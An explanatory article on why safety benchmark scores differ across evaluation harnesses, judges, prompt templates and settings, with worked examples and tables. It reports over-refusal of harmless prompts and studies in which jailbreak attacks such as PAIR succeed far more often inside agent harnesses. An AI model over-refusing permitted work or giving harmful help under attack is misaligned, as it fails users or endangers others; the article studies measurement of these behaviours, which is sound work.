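# Comparing safety benchmark results across evaluation harnesses and model versions

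## What goes into a safety benchmark score

A safety benchmark measures how safely a language model behaves, using a fixed set of test prompts, called items, and a scoring rule. Many items are harmful requests that the model should decline. Others are harmless requests that sound dangerous, or questions that invite a false or prejudiced answer. AI companies, academic groups and government institutes run these benchmarks on new models and usually publish the result as one percentage, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refused.

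That percentage depends on the harness and the judge as well as the model, though readers tend to treat it as a property of the model alone. The harness is the software and settings that send the items to the model, collect its responses and compute the score. The judge classifies each response, and can be a text-matching rule, a trained classifier, a second language model with instructions, or a person. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example from outside safety, in which the model LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because the scores came from different harnesses.

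### The benchmarks and the software

Benchmarks that go by the name of safety or alignment measure quite different things, and several of them have nothing to do with refusal:

- HarmBench asks for 510 harmful behaviours, from cybercrime to harassment, and measures how often a model carries them out, usually under attacks designed to get round its safeguards.
- XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, and measures how often a model refuses each kind.
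- TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
- BBQ measures whether a model falls back on social stereotypes when it answers questions about people.
- CrowS-Pairs measures whether a model finds a stereotyping sentence more probable than a matched sentence about another group.
- ToxiGen measures how a model handles implicit hate, using machine-written statements about minority groups.

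Only XSTest measures refusal directly. HarmBench's judge checks whether a response shows the harmful behaviour, and refusing is one way to avoid showing it. The last four are not designed to account for refusal, but a model that answers in free text may still refuse, and the harness then has to score that reply somehow. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) use all of these benchmarks except HarmBench and deliberately call them "alignment-related" rather than "safety" benchmarks.

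Three harnesses account for much of the published work. The lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, is a general library for running many benchmarks on a model. HELM, from Stanford University, runs models through a common set of scenarios and metrics. According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), HELM's safety edition standardises the choice of benchmarks and the automated judges, and rates open-ended responses on a three-level scale. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a framework for writing and running evaluations. Its companion repository, inspect_evals, contains more than 70 ready-made evaluations.

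### One request, step by step

Take an invented item: "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's front door?"

The evaluator first has to decide which items to include. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 400 behaviours that need only text and 110 that come with an image, and 100 of the total are set aside for development. A "HarmBench score" could therefore rest on all 510 items, the 400 text-only items, or the 410 that remain without the development set. Two runs with the same setup can also use different items. When Batzner and colleagues reran HELM benchmarks on their own machines, the rerun of one data-matching test selected different examples from the official run, because the order of rows had changed somewhere in the data-processing software.

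Next, the harness puts the question into a prompt template, which may add instructions about the answer's format or a few worked examples. There may also be a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that users normally don't see. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared how four libraries present the same multiple-choice science test, GPQA-Diamond, and found that each presents it differently.

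The system prompt can affect refusals more than anything else in the template. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's Llama 2 chat model on their harmless prompts. The model fully refused 38% of them with its original system prompt and 14% without it. Both runs used the same model weights (the numbers learned in training).

The score also depends on the generation settings. Temperature controls how random the choice of each next piece of text is, and its default was 0 in one of Epoch AI's four libraries, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth. A length limit cuts the response off after a given number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Mazeika and colleagues found that this limit alone could change the measured success rate of attacks by up to 30% under the text-matching judges used in earlier work, plausibly because a response that is cut off may end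 before the phrase the judge is set to match. They fixed the limit at 512 tokens.

The evaluator also decides how many times to send each prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that most safety benchmarks send each prompt once, often at temperature zero. A model that refuses the lock question once but would answer it on the fifth attempt is therefore scored the same as a model that always refuses.

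Changing a setting does not always measurably change the score. Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond and got averages between 74% and 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so a spread that size could be due to chance. This is some evidence that these settings matter little when reasoning models take knowledge tests, but the Llama 2 result is a reason not to assume the same for refusals.

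The wrapped question then goes to a served system, meaning everything behind a model name that produces a response, including the weights, hidden instructions, filters, numerical precision, software and routing. If a filter in front of the model blocks the lock question, the evaluator records a refusal even though the model never received the request. For open models, the response also depends on the hosting company. Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty responses or cut them off well short of the length limit, and that some had a lower limit than they advertised. The provider can also change any part of the system later without changing the model's name.

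Li and colleagues distinguish two ways of scoring a model. In the first, the model writes an answer and the harness extracts a label from it. In the second, the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to several fixed options and takes the highest. The model writes nothing in this case, so it cannot decline in its own words. Li and colleagues ran even XSTest both ways, so a published XSTest score may come from either.

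If the response contains text, the judge classifies it. Röttger and colleagues had two people label each response, and the two agreed on 93.8% to 98.4% of cases, depending on the model. Most evaluators automate this step. Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate classifiers on three difficult kinds of response: a refusal followed by the harmful content, a random harmless paragraph, and harmful text for a different request. Many of the classifiers then in use were not robust to these responses.

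Finally the harness averages the verdicts. With a small addition to the notation of Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the whole procedure is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(L(t(P_i);\phi),\,P_i\big)$$

where $P_i$ is an item, $t$ the template, $L$ the served system, $\phi$ its settings (the system prompt among them), and $J$ the judge, which returns 1 or 0. The formula looks innocent, but someone still has to decide what happens to responses that are neither a clear 1 nor a clear 0. Llama 2 with its system prompt partially refused another 21.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so its refusal rate is 38% or 59.6%, depending on where the partial cases go.

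### What a published score leaves out

A results table typically gives the left-hand side of that formula, the names of the model and the benchmark. Batzner and colleagues measured how often other details are reported, using results collected in 31 formats, from harness logs to leaderboards. Averaged across formats, the model's name was present 100% of the time, an identifier for the metric 77%, the hosting platform 27%, and the temperature and the length limit 23% each. These averages cover AI evaluations of all kinds and weight each format equally, regardless of how many results it contains. The platform was missing or marked unknown for 98% of individual results.

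Unreported settings make benchmark results harder for others to reproduce. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the maintainers of inspect_evals check each new implementation. They run leading models on part of the benchmark and expect to land within 5% of the original result. The paper reports that larger deviations are "fairly common" because authors do not publish the temperature or the exact endpoint they called.

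A paper can state its generation settings in a few lines. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a preliminary comparison of static prompt benchmarks. It reports that this comparison used one deterministic completion per item at temperature 0, with a limit of 8,192 tokens and no explicit override of top-p (a setting that excludes unlikely words).

### Three rates that come apart

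Most safety results are reported as one of three rates. The refusal rate is the share of items that the model declined, according to the judge. The harmful-response rate, called the attack success rate in papers about attacks, is the share of harmful requests that led to a response the judge found harmful. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declined.

The two need not add up to 100%, because a reply can count as compliance without containing usable instructions. The table shows six possible replies to the lock question. The refusal columns follow the rules of Röttger and colleagues, which count a reply that offers only alternatives as a full refusal and any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, even if it is inaccurate or irrelevant. The harm column shows how a judge would score each reply if it checked only for usable instructions.

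| Reply | Refusal? | Harmful? | Over-refusal, had the request been harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safe redirection (suggests ringing the neighbour, nothing more) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Partial answer (declines, then explains the method) | Partial | Yes | Partial |
| Irrelevant answer (tries, but gives nothing usable) | No | No | No |
| Empty output | No rule | No | No rule |
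| Full answer | No | Yes | No |

Suppose a model responds to six harmful requests, giving each of these replies once. Its harmful-response rate is 33%. Its refusal rate is also 33% if only full refusals count, 50% if the partial answer counts too, and 67% if the harness also counts the empty reply. Only the 67% refusal rate adds up to 100% with the harmful-response rate, and this is a coincidence, because the partial answer is in both counts and the irrelevant answer is in neither.

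Empty outputs are a particular problem because software often scores them as zero by default. Batzner and colleagues found this in official HELM records for the model Pythia on a reasoning test. In a safety benchmark, a default zero makes the model look safer if 1 means "harmful" and less safe if 1 means "safe".

The over-refusal rate needs its own items because harmful requests can't reveal it. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on the other two. XSTest found the opposite case in Mistral's 7B model. With no system prompt, it fully refused just 0.8% of the harmless prompts, a nearly ideal result, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most studies of attacks equate safety with refusal, and that other researchers increasingly dispute this. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, concludes that anyone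 comparing results has to record what each metric means and how the evaluators computed it.

### Running it again

Checking a score can mean at least three things, and the terms for them are used inconsistently. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that some disciplines use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in opposite senses. For benchmark scores, it helps to use two definitions from measurement science and one from the Academies.

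Repeating a run means running it again without changing anything. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), an international standard, defines repeatability conditions as the same method used on identical items, in the same facility, by the same operator with the same equipment, within a short time. For the lock question, this means the same harness sends the same prompt to the same served system twice in one afternoon.

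Reproducing a result, in ISO's sense, keeps the method and the items and changes the facility, the operators and the equipment: another team runs the benchmark on its own installation. (The Academies use "reproducibility" for something narrower, obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis.)

The Academies define replicating a finding as reaching consistent results in separate studies of the same question, each with its own data. Replicating a benchmark finding therefore requires new test items. For example, the finding that one model refuses more often than another on XSTest replicates if that model also refuses more often on a new set of prompts written for the same purpose.

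Under the ISO definition, reproduction requires the same method. Benchmark comparisons often fail this condition, because two harnesses may use different methods even when they run a benchmark of the same name. On TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues found that lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the reference answers, while Inspect compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. The resulting scores are closer to two different measurements than to a repeat of the same measurement. The standard also covers only results on a continuous scale, so it fits the averaged rate better than the yes-or-no verdict on a single item.

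ISO also cautions that a difference between two batches of a product does not indicate a difference in quality if ordinary measurement variation could have produced it, and the same applies to models. Chouldechova and colleagues go further, giving two conditions that together make attack success rates comparable. It must make sense to compare the quantities being measured, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. In their example, a medical trial fails the first condition because it compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, a problem that a larger sample cannot fix.

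Benchmark readers often have to compare scores that were produced in different ways. For example, one laboratory might use Inspect and a language model judge, and report in March that its model refused 94% of harmful requests. Another might use HELM and a different judge, and report 88% in September. Whether the six-point difference is evidence about the models depends on which items, templates, settings, judges and dates the two results share.

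## Why two harnesses give the same model different scores

Two harnesses can give the same model scores more than 20 points apart on benchmarks with the same name, even when the evaluator chooses the same settings in both. Li and colleagues found gaps of this size when they ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, through lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect. In each harness, they used greedy decoding (the model always takes the most probable next token), put no worked examples in the prompt and drew 300 items per benchmark.

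| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.460 | 0.617 | 0.677 | 21.7 points |
| BBQ | – | 0.910 | 0.683 | 22.7 points |
| ToxiGen | 0.753 | – | – | – |

A dash means the package version used did not include the benchmark. The model picks the true answer on TruthfulQA less than half the time according to lm-evaluation-harness and about two-thirds of the time according to Inspect.

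### What each package scores

On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full reference answers, while Inspect compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. Inspect therefore prints the lettered options in the prompt and looks up the correct letter in a separate table. According to Li and colleagues, HELM joins the question to each answer and ranks the answers by the likelihood of the joined text. The harnesses also format the prompt differently.

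Nobody knows how much each of these differences contributes to the 21.7 points. Li and colleagues explain that separating them would require editing the task definitions in all three packages, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not as their main result.

There is also a problem with the items. Each package drew its own 300 with the same random seed, but nothing forced the three draws to match. This probably isn't the main cause of the large gaps. If the draws were random and independent, the difference between 0.460 and 0.677 would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the gap is more than five standard errors wide. The 6-point gap between HELM and Inspect on TruthfulQA is only about one and a half standard errors, and could easily come from the items. (This calculation assumes that the packages sample from the same pool of questions. If one package's version of BBQ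 had more easy questions than the other's, the items could explain more of that gap.)

Inspect's score is 6 points above HELM's on TruthfulQA but 22.7 points below it on BBQ. This suggests that neither package consistently gives higher scores, so readers can't correct for the difference by subtracting a constant.

### How the same probabilities can be right and wrong

Suppose a benchmark asks "Does sugar make children hyperactive?" and has two reference answers. The false one is "Yes" and the true one is "No, controlled studies have found no such effect". The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" a probability of 0.60 as the first word of its reply. After "No", it gives each of the eight remaining pieces of the true answer (seven words and a comma) a probability of 0.80. These probabilities are invented.

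If the harness lets the model write its answer with greedy decoding, the model starts with "No" and carries on to the end of the true answer. The harness records a correct response. If the harness instead compares the probabilities of the full answers, it gets

$$P(\text{Yes}) = 0.30, \qquad P(\text{No, controlled studies}\ldots) = 0.60 \times 0.80^{8} \approx 0.10$$

and records a wrong one. The true answer loses because it is longer, and every extra word multiplies its probability by a number below one. Some scoring rules correct for length by taking the (geometric) average probability per token. Under such a rule the true answer wins again, by 0.77 to 0.30.

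Comparing letters also changes the prompt, which now includes the options. The model's ranking of "A" and "B" may not match the ranking given by any of the numbers above.

Batzner and colleagues describe a real example of the length problem from outside safety. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and two evaluation scripts calculated Llama-2-7B's perplexity on the same text as 5.47 and 8.79. The model's total error was identical in both, but one script divided it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words.

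### The 612-cell grid

The main experiment in *SafetyRepro* removes the differences between packages by staying inside one harness, which Li and colleagues wrote themselves. They varied four settings:

- The prompt template was a minimal question, a question with a role for the model to play, a detailed instruction, or a request to reason step by step.
- Decoding was greedy, or random at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7.
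- The prompt contained zero, three or five worked examples.
- The scoring path was either free text, from which a text-matching rule extracted a label, or the most probable of the fixed options.

The study tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B on TruthfulQA, BBQ, ToxiGen, XSTest and CrowS-Pairs. It excluded some combinations of settings because random decoding doesn't affect the probabilities of fixed options and CrowS-Pairs has no free-text version. This left 12 configurations per model on CrowS-Pairs and 48 on each of the other four benchmarks, or 612 combinations of model, benchmark and configuration in total.

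Qwen's scores on the same TruthfulQA questions ranged from 14.0% to 69.3%, a spread of 55 points. Changing only the scoring path moved its score by up to 46.8 points. Each model's scores varied by roughly 40 points on XSTest and by at most 8 points on CrowS-Pairs.

Some of the lowest scores may come from broken runs. All three models have the same minimum, 50.5%, on both XSTest and ToxiGen, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. A run that gave every item the same label would score about 50% if the two labels were equally common. So the full ranges probably include some configurations that a careful evaluator would have thrown out.

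Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from the model and how much from the settings. They used only the free-text runs, so their estimates don't include the effect of switching the scoring path.

| Benchmark | Model | Settings | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 9.1% | 34.7% | 44.8% |
| ToxiGen | 1.8% | 26.6% | 48.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 25.4% | 18.7% | 41.0% |
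| XSTest | 9.3% | 22.2% | 53.9% |

On three of the four benchmarks, the settings account for more of the variation in scores than the choice of model does, though I would be careful with the exact ratios. The remaining variation is unexplained.

The three models perform similarly on ToxiGen, so the choice of model accounts for little of the variation in scores. Its share would have been larger if one of the three had been much stronger than the others. Another standard method of dividing the variance also lowers the ratio of the settings' share to the model's share, from 14.9 to 4.3 on ToxiGen and from 2.4 to 1.3 on XSTest.

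Interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another, account for the largest share on every benchmark. If a harness raised every model's score by the same amount, subtracting one model's score from another's would remove the effect. Subtraction does not remove an interaction between model and settings, and some configurations in this grid even reverse the order of the models. But the interactions column also includes interactions between two settings, such as template and decoding, so it does not show how much would remain after the subtraction.

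The grid is narrow in other ways. All three models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits. Each benchmark had one fixed sample of 292 or 295 items. Li and colleagues checked each of these limits on a few configurations:

- **Model size.** With Qwen's 32-billion-parameter version in place of the 7-billion one, the range on XSTest shrank from 34.6 points to 6.8, but the range on TruthfulQA grew from 49.4 to 63.1. Yi showed the same pattern.
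- **Compression.** Going from 4-bit to 16-bit weights moved the typical score by 1.7 points, and one XSTest score by 20.7.
- **Items.** Three different 80% subsamples of the TruthfulQA items changed no score by more than 3.8 points.

The result for model size matters most for interpreting current models' scores. It suggests that larger models may be much less sensitive to the harness on some benchmarks but no less sensitive on others. Data from two model families is not enough to predict which benchmarks will show the reduction.

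### What the model receives

Developers train chat models on text with special markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. The chat template adds these markers, and a harness can apply it or leave it out. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that applying the template lowered the rate of harmful responses for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but raised it for Qwen3-4B.

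System prompts and other added instructions can have a larger effect. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) measured the share of safe responses on HarmBench with and without a safety prompt. The prompt raised Qwen3-8B's share from 64.3% to 96.8%, and Llama-2-7B's from 89.7% to 95.8%. Qwen3-8B went from the least safe of the four models compared, 25 points behind Llama-2-7B, to the safest, and all four scored within 4 points of each other with the prompt. A harness that adds a safety prompt without disclosing it could hide most of the difference between these models.

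Adding worked examples to a prompt can undo some of the effect of a safety prompt. With one safety prompt, Qwen-7B gave safe responses 94.9% of the time, but 80.7% when the prompt also included examples.

A harness can also cut off part of the prompt before it reaches the model. An earlier version of Li and colleagues' code limited prompts to 2,048 tokens and removed any excess from the end. In a prompt with several worked examples, the test question comes at the end, so the model sometimes received the examples without the question. The corrected code cuts from the beginning, which removes some of the examples instead.

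Li and colleagues fixed this bug along with seven others and compared the old and new scores in all 612 cells. Scores with five worked examples rose by only 1.6 points on average, but one score moved by 51 points. They can't attribute all of the difference to truncation, because another bug made the parser search for some answers only in the first 64 to 96 characters of a response. Still, both sets of scores came from the same harness with the same nominal settings, and only the code version differed.

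### Length limits and reasoning text

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues studied how limits on response length distorted attack success rates. These limits are a bigger problem for reasoning models, which write out a long passage of reasoning before the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, explains that when an evaluator copies a limit from an older setup, the model reaches it while still reasoning and scores zero because it never gives an answer. The guide recommends checking how often responses hit the limit before trusting any score.

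Epoch AI found that OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B needs a limit of more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA-Diamond properly, and some hosting companies don't allow that many. HarmBench's standard limit is 512 tokens.

On a test of harmful requests, cutting off responses can make the model look safer, because a response that stops before the answer may contain nothing harmful.

Harnesses also differ in whether the judge sees the model's reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) labels only the final answer, as either a refusal or compliance. *Chain of Risk* (2026) scores the reasoning and the answer separately, because a model may reason through harmful content and then refuse, or reason harmlessly and then give a harmful answer.

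Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, define three versions of the harmful-response rate. One judges only the answer, one judges the reasoning and the answer separately and counts the response as harmful if either is, and one shows the judge the whole output at once. The either-or version, for a request $x$ and a response $y$, is

$$h^{\text{Any}}(x,y) = \max\{h(x, y^{\text{tr}}),\; a(y)\,h(x, y^{\text{ans}})\}$$

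where $h$ is 1 if the judge finds harmful assistance and 0 otherwise, $y^{\text{tr}}$ is the reasoning, $y^{\text{ans}}$ is the answer, and $a(y)$ is 1 if the response contains an answer at all. The answer-only rate leaves out responses with no answer. Latif and colleagues recommend reporting the share of responses that have one, since a missing answer is not a successful refusal.

A hypothetical test with 100 harmful requests to a reasoning model shows how far these rules can diverge. Twenty responses hit the length limit before giving an answer. Of the other 80, 16 give a harmful answer and 64 refuse. The judge also finds harmful content in the reasoning of 10 of the refusals and 5 of the unfinished responses.

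| Rule | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|
| Judge the answer, count missing answers as harmless | 16/100 = 16% |
| Judge the answer, leave missing answers out | 16/80 = 20% |
| Judge the reasoning and the answer, count either | 31/100 = 31% |

The refusal rate also depends on how the harness treats unfinished responses. It is 64% if the harness counts them as non-refusals, 80% if it excludes them, and 84% if it counts them as refusals.

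Whether the model reasons is often a setting too. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off, and judged only the final answers. Turning reasoning on raised the harmful-response rate at every size, from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8-billion one. When they compared only the prompts that had an answer in both modes, the increases changed by less than a percentage point, so missing answers explain little of the effect in this case.

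An evaluator may not know which mode ran. Epoch AI sent requests to gpt-oss through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to different hosts, and found that the reasoning effort setting did not reach Amazon Bedrock correctly. On Bedrock, the model performed the same at all three levels.

### Errors and blocked requests

Some requests never produce a response that the harness can score. The host may be overloaded, the connection may time out, or a filter may block the request. The harness can retry, drop the item, or count it as a refusal, a failure or a success.

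Epoch AI handles failed requests differently for different purposes. When it compared hosting companies, it retried each failed request up to three times and scored it as a wrong answer if it still failed, which substantially lowered the scores of hosts that were often overloaded. For its public results, it reports a score only once no errors remain, except in extreme cases.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark for agents working on biological tasks, counts refusals by the model separately from blocks by the provider. It reports both as shares of all attempts and counts a run that produces no output as not blocked. Its pass rate excludes runs that ended in a refusal or an error. This design is reasonable, but the refusal rate and pass rate have different denominators, so combining them would give a wrong result.

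The distinction between a model and its filters matters when comparing open and commercial systems. *UniSAFE* (2026), which tests models that handle both text and images, found no sign of working safety filters in any of its open models, while the commercial ones blocked or refused unsafe requests. Dropping blocked requests as errors leaves out part of what makes the commercial system safe, while counting them as refusals attributes the filter's effect to the model.

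Responses can also go missing after the model has produced them. In Li and colleagues' grid, the parser found a label in 88% of ToxiGen responses and 91% of XSTest responses under the step-by-step template, and in only 48% and 60% in the worst runs. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports an audit that found 109 refusal-score files missing for HarmBench alone. The paper shows averages that depend on these scores only where the scores exist.

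Faults like these don't necessarily cancel out. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) lists ten defects in its own pipeline for testing encoded prompts, and six of them made models look safer than they were. In one of the six, the judge counted a response as a refusal when the model had only repeated the prompt. The paper points out that a broken safety test tends to report no successful attacks, which gives nobody a reason to look for a bug.

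### Refusal rates across harnesses

Searches of the 2025 and 2026 literature found no study that runs one refusal benchmark through several evaluation packages and compares the refusal rates. The three-package comparison left out XSTest, a refusal benchmark that Li and colleagues ran only in their own harness. They also appear to have scored XSTest by whether the model chose the correct one of two labels for each prompt, rather than by how often it refused.

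Such a study would first have to find packages that report the same quantity. HELM's safety edition includes HarmBench but, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), reports the average score from two language model judges on a five-point scale. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* describes a three-level scale for an earlier release. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, only a perfect score from both judges counted as a pass, which gave a pass rate of 67% on HarmBench. A looser cut-off could only have raised that figure. Over-refusal might be the easiest rate to start with, since *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found a correlation of 0.990 between two judges' results on over-refusal and only 0.356 on harmful compliance.

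There is more evidence about agent harnesses, a different kind of software that gives a model tools, memory and a series of steps to work through. These harnesses change what the model does as well as how an evaluator measures it. On the same day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. Safety results can vary as much. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 54.7%, 12.6% and 23.8% of the time in three agent harnesses.

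*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) measured refusals directly, using a detector that looks for typical refusal phrases. GPT-6-Luna and GPT-5.5 both refused far less often inside an agent harness, but only GPT-5.5 became more likely to give a harmful answer. GPT-6-Luna refused 46.0% of direct requests on its own and 8.7% inside DrugAgent, a harness for drug research, while its attack success rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. Under PAIR, an automated attack, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 80% on its own to 6% inside ChemToolAgent, a chemistry harness, and its attack success rate rose from 2% to 60%.

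## How a response comes to be counted as a refusal

A judge other than the phrase detector could have counted more or fewer refusals in the same responses from GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. Every kind of judge makes mistakes. Mistakes that mostly go in one direction distort the refusal rate the most, because they don't cancel out.

### The four kinds of judge

A phrase matcher searches a response for wording such as "I can't help with that". It takes almost no compute and always classifies the same text the same way. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used one to score responses to 15 requests for harmful biological work. Its matcher scans the first 600 characters and counts empty or blocked responses as refusals. On a separate sample of 150 prompts, the matcher agreed with a panel of three language models 97.3% of the time. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the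 matcher missed.

A matcher can also wrongly count a response as a refusal when it opens with a refusal phrase but then gives the harmful content. Weidener and colleagues found no such cases, but their sample didn't include attacks designed to produce them.

A trained classifier is a model trained on labelled examples specifically to judge responses. What it counts as harmful depends on those examples, and may not match the benchmark's definition. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares two such classifiers with human raters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 matched the raters on 94.8% of 97 responses. Google's ShieldGemma agreed with them less often and missed 10 responses that the raters had judged compliant, so an attack would look less successful with ShieldGemma as the judge.

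The third option is a general-purpose language model with a rubric, a set of written instructions defining the labels. It can recognise a hedged refusal, and the evaluator can change the definitions without training anything. But the errors depend on which model is used. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark about human rights, Grok, Gemini and the Arabic model Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, in Fanar's case by up to twenty to one. ChatGPT tended to do the opposite. Adding worked examples to Fanar's instructions cut its ratio to about five to one.

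Language models also sometimes refuse to act as judges. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label 800 responses to harmful requests. The model declined to label 34, which Dahir labelled by hand. Another judge model, Fanar, disproportionately declined cases that contained violations, so an evaluator who drops unjudged responses may be dropping the worst ones. *JudgeSense* (2026) recommends reporting the judge's refusal rate separately and comparing judges on the items that they all labelled.

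Researchers usually check the other three methods against human labels, but human labelling is slow and expensive, so the samples are small and the labeller is often an author of the study. When Dahir checked the judge's work, the spreadsheet showed the judge's label and reasons next to each response, which could have influenced Dahir's decisions. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) also relied on one author, but hid the judge's verdict and the name of the model.

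### Partial answers

Suppose a model answers the lock question with "I can't help you break in. In general, people open this kind of lock with a tension wrench and a pick." Different studies' rules would treat this reply differently:

- A phrase matcher counts it as a refusal.
- Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, has a "partial" label for limited information with caveats or warnings, which fits it well.
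- Dahir's rubric counts it as compliance if the general principles are concrete enough to advance the request, and otherwise as refused or unclear.
- *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, so the verdict depends on whether naming two tools is enough.
- The judge in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* has no partial label, and must choose between refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance.

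In Larsen's data, two judges labelled the same 35,005 responses to harmful requests from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The last two columns of the table convert the judges' three labels into two.

| Judge | Refuse | Partial | Comply | Refusal rate, partial counted as compliance | Refusal rate, partial counted as refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30,453 | 2,597 | 1,955 | 87.0% | 94.4% |
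| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28,136 | 3,954 | 2,915 | 80.4% | 91.7% |

The refusal rate for a single set of responses therefore ranges from 80.4% to 94.4%. The gap between the judges shrinks from 6.6 to 2.7 percentage points when partial answers count as refusals, because many of their disagreements were about whether a response was a full or partial refusal.

The two judges gave the same label 89.1% of the time. Of the 2,723 responses that only one judge labelled "refuse", Llama labelled 2,520. The prompt template that Larsen prints names the three labels without defining them, so each judge may have applied a different definition. No people labelled these responses, so there is no way to tell which judge was more accurate.

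Even with finer labels, researchers must choose which ones count as refusals, but readers can see that choice and make a different one. Weidener and colleagues used five labels for 19 models' responses to 141 prompts about protein design. The models complied fully 52.8% of the time, complied partially 15.8%, deflected 1.1% and refused outright 29.1%, while the remaining 1.3% of responses were off-topic, cut off or otherwise lacked content. The refusal rate is 30.2% if it includes outright refusals and deflections, 31.5% if it also includes that last group, and 47.3% if it includes partial compliance as well.

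Even this paper is inconsistent about its main metric. The methods section defines it as outright refusals plus unresponsive replies, and the results section as outright refusals plus deflections. The two definitions give similar overall figures, 30.4% and 30.2%, but the gap could be much larger for a model that often deflects.

The paper's defense of the yes-or-no version of its metric is also flawed. On 257 responses, the three judges on the panel all chose different labels. Weidener and colleagues point out that the final label was some form of non-answer in 256 of these cases, and conclude that the judges disagreed only about the type of refusal. However, any three different labels from this set of five must include at least one form of non-answer, and the panel broke ties by taking the most restrictive label. The result would look much the same if one judge had chosen "refused", another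 full compliance and the third partial compliance. The problem affects only 2% of responses.

A third label can also prevent a serious misreading. Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 of Dahir's harmful requests in English. In Somali it refused 7, gave substantive help with 12, and answered the other 81 with replies that Dahir's rubric classes as unclear, mostly because they were incoherent or in the wrong language. An evaluator who treated every non-refusal as compliance would report a 93% compliance rate rather than 12%.

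### Twelve prompts with one definition of harm

The wording of a judge's instructions can change the score even when the definition of harm and the judge stay the same. The most direct evidence is an experiment from April 2026 by Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*

Zhang collected one response from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged all of these responses 12 times, with a different prompt each time. All 12 prompts define a response as harmful if it gives specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour, and as not harmful if it refuses, redirects or stays general. They differ in three ways:

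- The judge either breaks the response into separate claims and checks each one, or assesses it as a whole.
- The prompt either casts the judge as an experienced safety expert, or simply describes the task.
- Each of the four resulting combinations comes in three wordings that are meant to be equivalent.

The table shows the harmful-response rates. The last column is the largest difference between wordings within one of the four combinations.

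| Model tested | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Range (points) | From rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

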